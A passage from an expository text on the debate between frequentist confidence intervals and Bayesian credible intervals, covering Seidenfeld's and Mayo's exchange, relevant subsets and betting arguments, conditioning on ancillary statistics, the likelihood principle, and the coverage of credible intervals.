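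Mayo (1981), in *In Defense of the Neyman-Pearson Theory of Confidence Intervals*, replies that there is nothing false about such an interval. The 95% measures "initial precision", the probability before the experiment that the rule will produce an interval containing the true value. Seidenfeld wants "final precision", the probability that this particular interval contains it, which frequentist theory has never provided.

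Mayo also argues that someone who already knows an upper limit for θ should look only for a lower one. The best 95% rule for this gives the interval from x/0.95 to 15, which is 10.53 to 15 when x is 10. The rule always excludes some values, but they are the ones that fit best. When x is 10, the likelihood of θ is 1/θ for values from 10 upwards, so it is highest at 10. When x is above 14.25, the lower limit is above 15 and the interval is empty. In a footnote, Mayo suggests reporting the single value 15 in such cases, or a short interval that ends there.

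Seidenfeld offered an alternative that is less often trivial. For x = 10, it consists of two pieces, 10 to 10.05 and 10.58 to 15. Mayo correctly objects that nothing in the data counts against the values in the gap, but Mayo's own interval also omits most of them.

A Bayesian who treats all values of θ up to 15 as equally probable gets a 95% credible interval of 10 to 14.70, barely shorter than the trivial one. One observation gives little information about θ here, and the trivial interval reflects that better than either of the more sophisticated alternatives.

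### Betting on recognizable subsets

Fisher argued that a probability applies to a particular case only if there is no recognizable subset, meaning no group of cases that includes this one, can be identified from the data and has a different frequency. In 1959 Robert Buehler made a version of this idea precise. Take a rule with coverage 1 − α. A set B of possible data is a relevant subset if, for some fixed ε above zero,

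$$P(\text{interval contains } \theta \mid \text{data in } B,\ \theta) \le 1 - \alpha - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

or if the coverage within B is at least 1 − α + ε for every θ.

The condition must hold for every θ so that an opponent can exploit it without knowing θ. Suppose a statistician gives the rule a 75% chance of being right whatever the two readings are, and so will buy or sell a ticket for 75p that pays £1 if the rule is right. The opponent buys a ticket when the readings differ and makes 25p for certain. When the readings agree, the opponent sells one and makes 25p on average. These bets give the opponent an average profit of 25p per experiment whatever θ is, though they don't guarantee a profit every time, unlike the bets against the player who answered 60% in the six-box game.

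A frequentist can decline to bet at that price after seeing the data, as Mayo's distinction allows. This avoids the loss but doesn't settle what price to accept instead. In *About the proof of the so called exact classical confidence intervals*, D'Agostini goes further and sees no logical reason to attach any level of confidence to such intervals. That is too strong, since 75% is a good price for someone who must bet before taking the readings.

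### Choosing which experiments to count

A frequentist can also respond by calculating coverage only over experiments that resemble the one performed. David Cox gave the standard example in 1958. Suppose a coin toss decides whether to measure something with a good instrument, which has a standard error of 1, or a poor one, which has a standard error of 10. A 95% interval calculated for the instrument used extends 1.96 either side of the reading with the good instrument and 19.6 with the poor one. If coverage only has to average 95% over the two results of the toss, the intervals with the shortest average length extend 2.7 and 16.8, which makes them about 10% shorter on average. But their coverage is 99.4% with the good instrument and only 90.6% with the poor one, so a scientist who got the poor one would be unwise to report 95%.

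Fisher called a feature of the data an ancillary statistic if its probabilities don't depend on the unknown quantity. The coin toss, whether two readings agree, and the gaps between failure times are all examples. Fisher recommended conditioning on such features, which means counting only experiments where they have the same values as in the observed data. If the rule for the failure times must have 90% coverage for each possible set of gaps, the shortest interval is again 11.2 to 12.0.

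Jack Kiefer proposed a more general method in 1977. Before the experiment, the statistician divides all possible data into groups, and afterwards reports the error rate for the group that occurred. Fixing the groups in advance prevents anyone from conditioning only when it makes the result look better. Suppose a quantity is either −1 or +1, and a reading of it has a standard error of 0.5. Choosing by the sign of the reading is wrong 2.3% of the time, and this figure is the same whether the reading is 0.01 or 1. If each group consists of a reading x and its mirror image −x, the error rate is

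$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{8|x|}}$$

which is 48% for a reading of 0.01 and 0.03% for a reading of 1. A Bayesian who started with equal probabilities would report the same numbers.

The difficulty is that nobody has found a general rule for choosing the groups, and Kiefer left the choice to the user. Sometimes no choice works. Berger and Wolpert describe an experiment with three possible outcomes and two hypotheses:

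| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under A | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Probability under B | 0.51% | 98.49% | 1% |

Suppose an experiment has three possible outcomes, and a sensible test chooses hypothesis B after outcomes 1 and 2 and hypothesis A after outcome 3. The test is wrong 1% of the time under either hypothesis. But outcome 1 is almost equally probable under both, so the error rate reported after it should be near 50%. Calculating error rates within groups of outcomes does not fix this. Any way of dividing three outcomes into groups leaves at least one on its own, and after that outcome the test is always right under one hypothesis and always wrong under the other. Grouping outcomes 1 and 3 gives error rates of 0.5% under A and 66% under B.

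Ancillary statistics don't always exist when they would be useful. Suppose an instrument displays θ exactly, except that with probability θ it wrongly displays zero. A positive reading is certain to be correct. But the chance of getting one depends on θ, so whether the reading is positive is not an ancillary statistic.

Some relevant subsets seem harmless. For two measurements from a bell curve with unknown centre and spread, the interval between them contains the centre half the time. Lawrence Brown found in 1967 that it contains the centre at least two-thirds of the time among pairs whose midpoint is less than 1.205 times the distance between the measurements away from zero. This holds for every centre and spread, and for any other point chosen in advance in place of zero. Berger and Wolpert still consider the interval reasonable, and conclude that a relevant subset is mainly a reason to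 think carefully about conditioning.

One proposed solution is to condition on all the data. Under the likelihood principle, all the evidence from an experiment is in the likelihood function for the observed results. Allan Birnbaum argued in 1962 that this principle follows from ignoring unused instruments and relying on sufficient summaries. On this view, coverage doesn't measure evidence, because it depends on data that didn't occur.

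Many frequentists think this goes too far. In an example from Loredo, an astronomer finds 5 stars of a certain type among 96, while a theory predicts 10%. Under that theory, if the plan was to examine 96 stars, the probability of finding five or fewer is 7%. If the plan was to continue until the fifth such star, the probability of needing at least 96 is 3%. The likelihood is proportional to a⁵(1 − a)⁹¹ under both plans, where a is the true share, so a Bayesian reaches the same conclusion either way. Loredo finds it absurd that the astronomer's intentions should matter. But frequentists take account of stopping plans because some plans, such as checking an interval up to ten times and stopping as soon as it excludes the value under test, produce many false alarms.

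### When a credible interval has poor coverage

Frequentists can bring a similar charge against Bayesians. In Seidenfeld's problem, the 95% credible interval with a flat prior runs from x to x^0.05 × 15^0.95. For a given θ, its coverage is

$$1 - \left(\frac{\theta}{15}\right)^{19}$$

| True θ | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 12 | 98.6% |
| 14 | 73% |
| 14.7 | 32% |
| 15 | 0% |

The interval's coverage, averaged over all values of θ from 0 to 15, is exactly 95%, as it must be if the prior is right. But if θ is 14.9 every time, the interval misses it in 88% of experiments, and someone who sells 95p tickets that pay £1 when the interval contains θ will make a large profit. Bickel's *A frequentist framework of inductive reasoning* uses a betting game to argue that only probabilities that match the coverage of confidence intervals are reliable.

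*Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014) explains that coverage is irrelevant to a purely Bayesian analysis, which considers only the actual measurements. This position is consistent, but it does not protect people who doubt the prior.

A different prior doesn't always help. Bahamyirou and Marchand, in *On the discrepancy between Bayes credibility and frequentist probability of coverage*, consider a measurement with a standard error of 1 when the true value lies between −1 and 1. With a flat prior, the shortest 95% credible interval has coverage of at least 95% for true values within about 0.69 of zero, but only about 82% at the two ends. They prove that no continuous prior symmetric about zero can raise the minimum above 84%, as long as the interval moves up with the reading and treats positive and negative readings alike. A 95% credible interval can't include the whole range, which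 has a posterior probability of 100%, so it must leave out −1 whenever the reading is positive. If the true value is −1, the reading is positive 16% of the time, which limits coverage there to 84%.

Bahamyirou and Marchand also prove that a confidence interval with at least 95% coverage for every true value must sometimes be the whole range from −1 to 1. Feldman and Cousins's method gives the whole range for any reading within about 0.64 of zero. So when the possible range is this narrow, a confidence interval will either be trivial for some readings, as Seidenfeld complained, or have poor coverage for some true values. The conflict weakens as the range widens. If the true value can be anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5, the upper bound on the Bayesian interval's minimum coverage rises from 84% to 93%.
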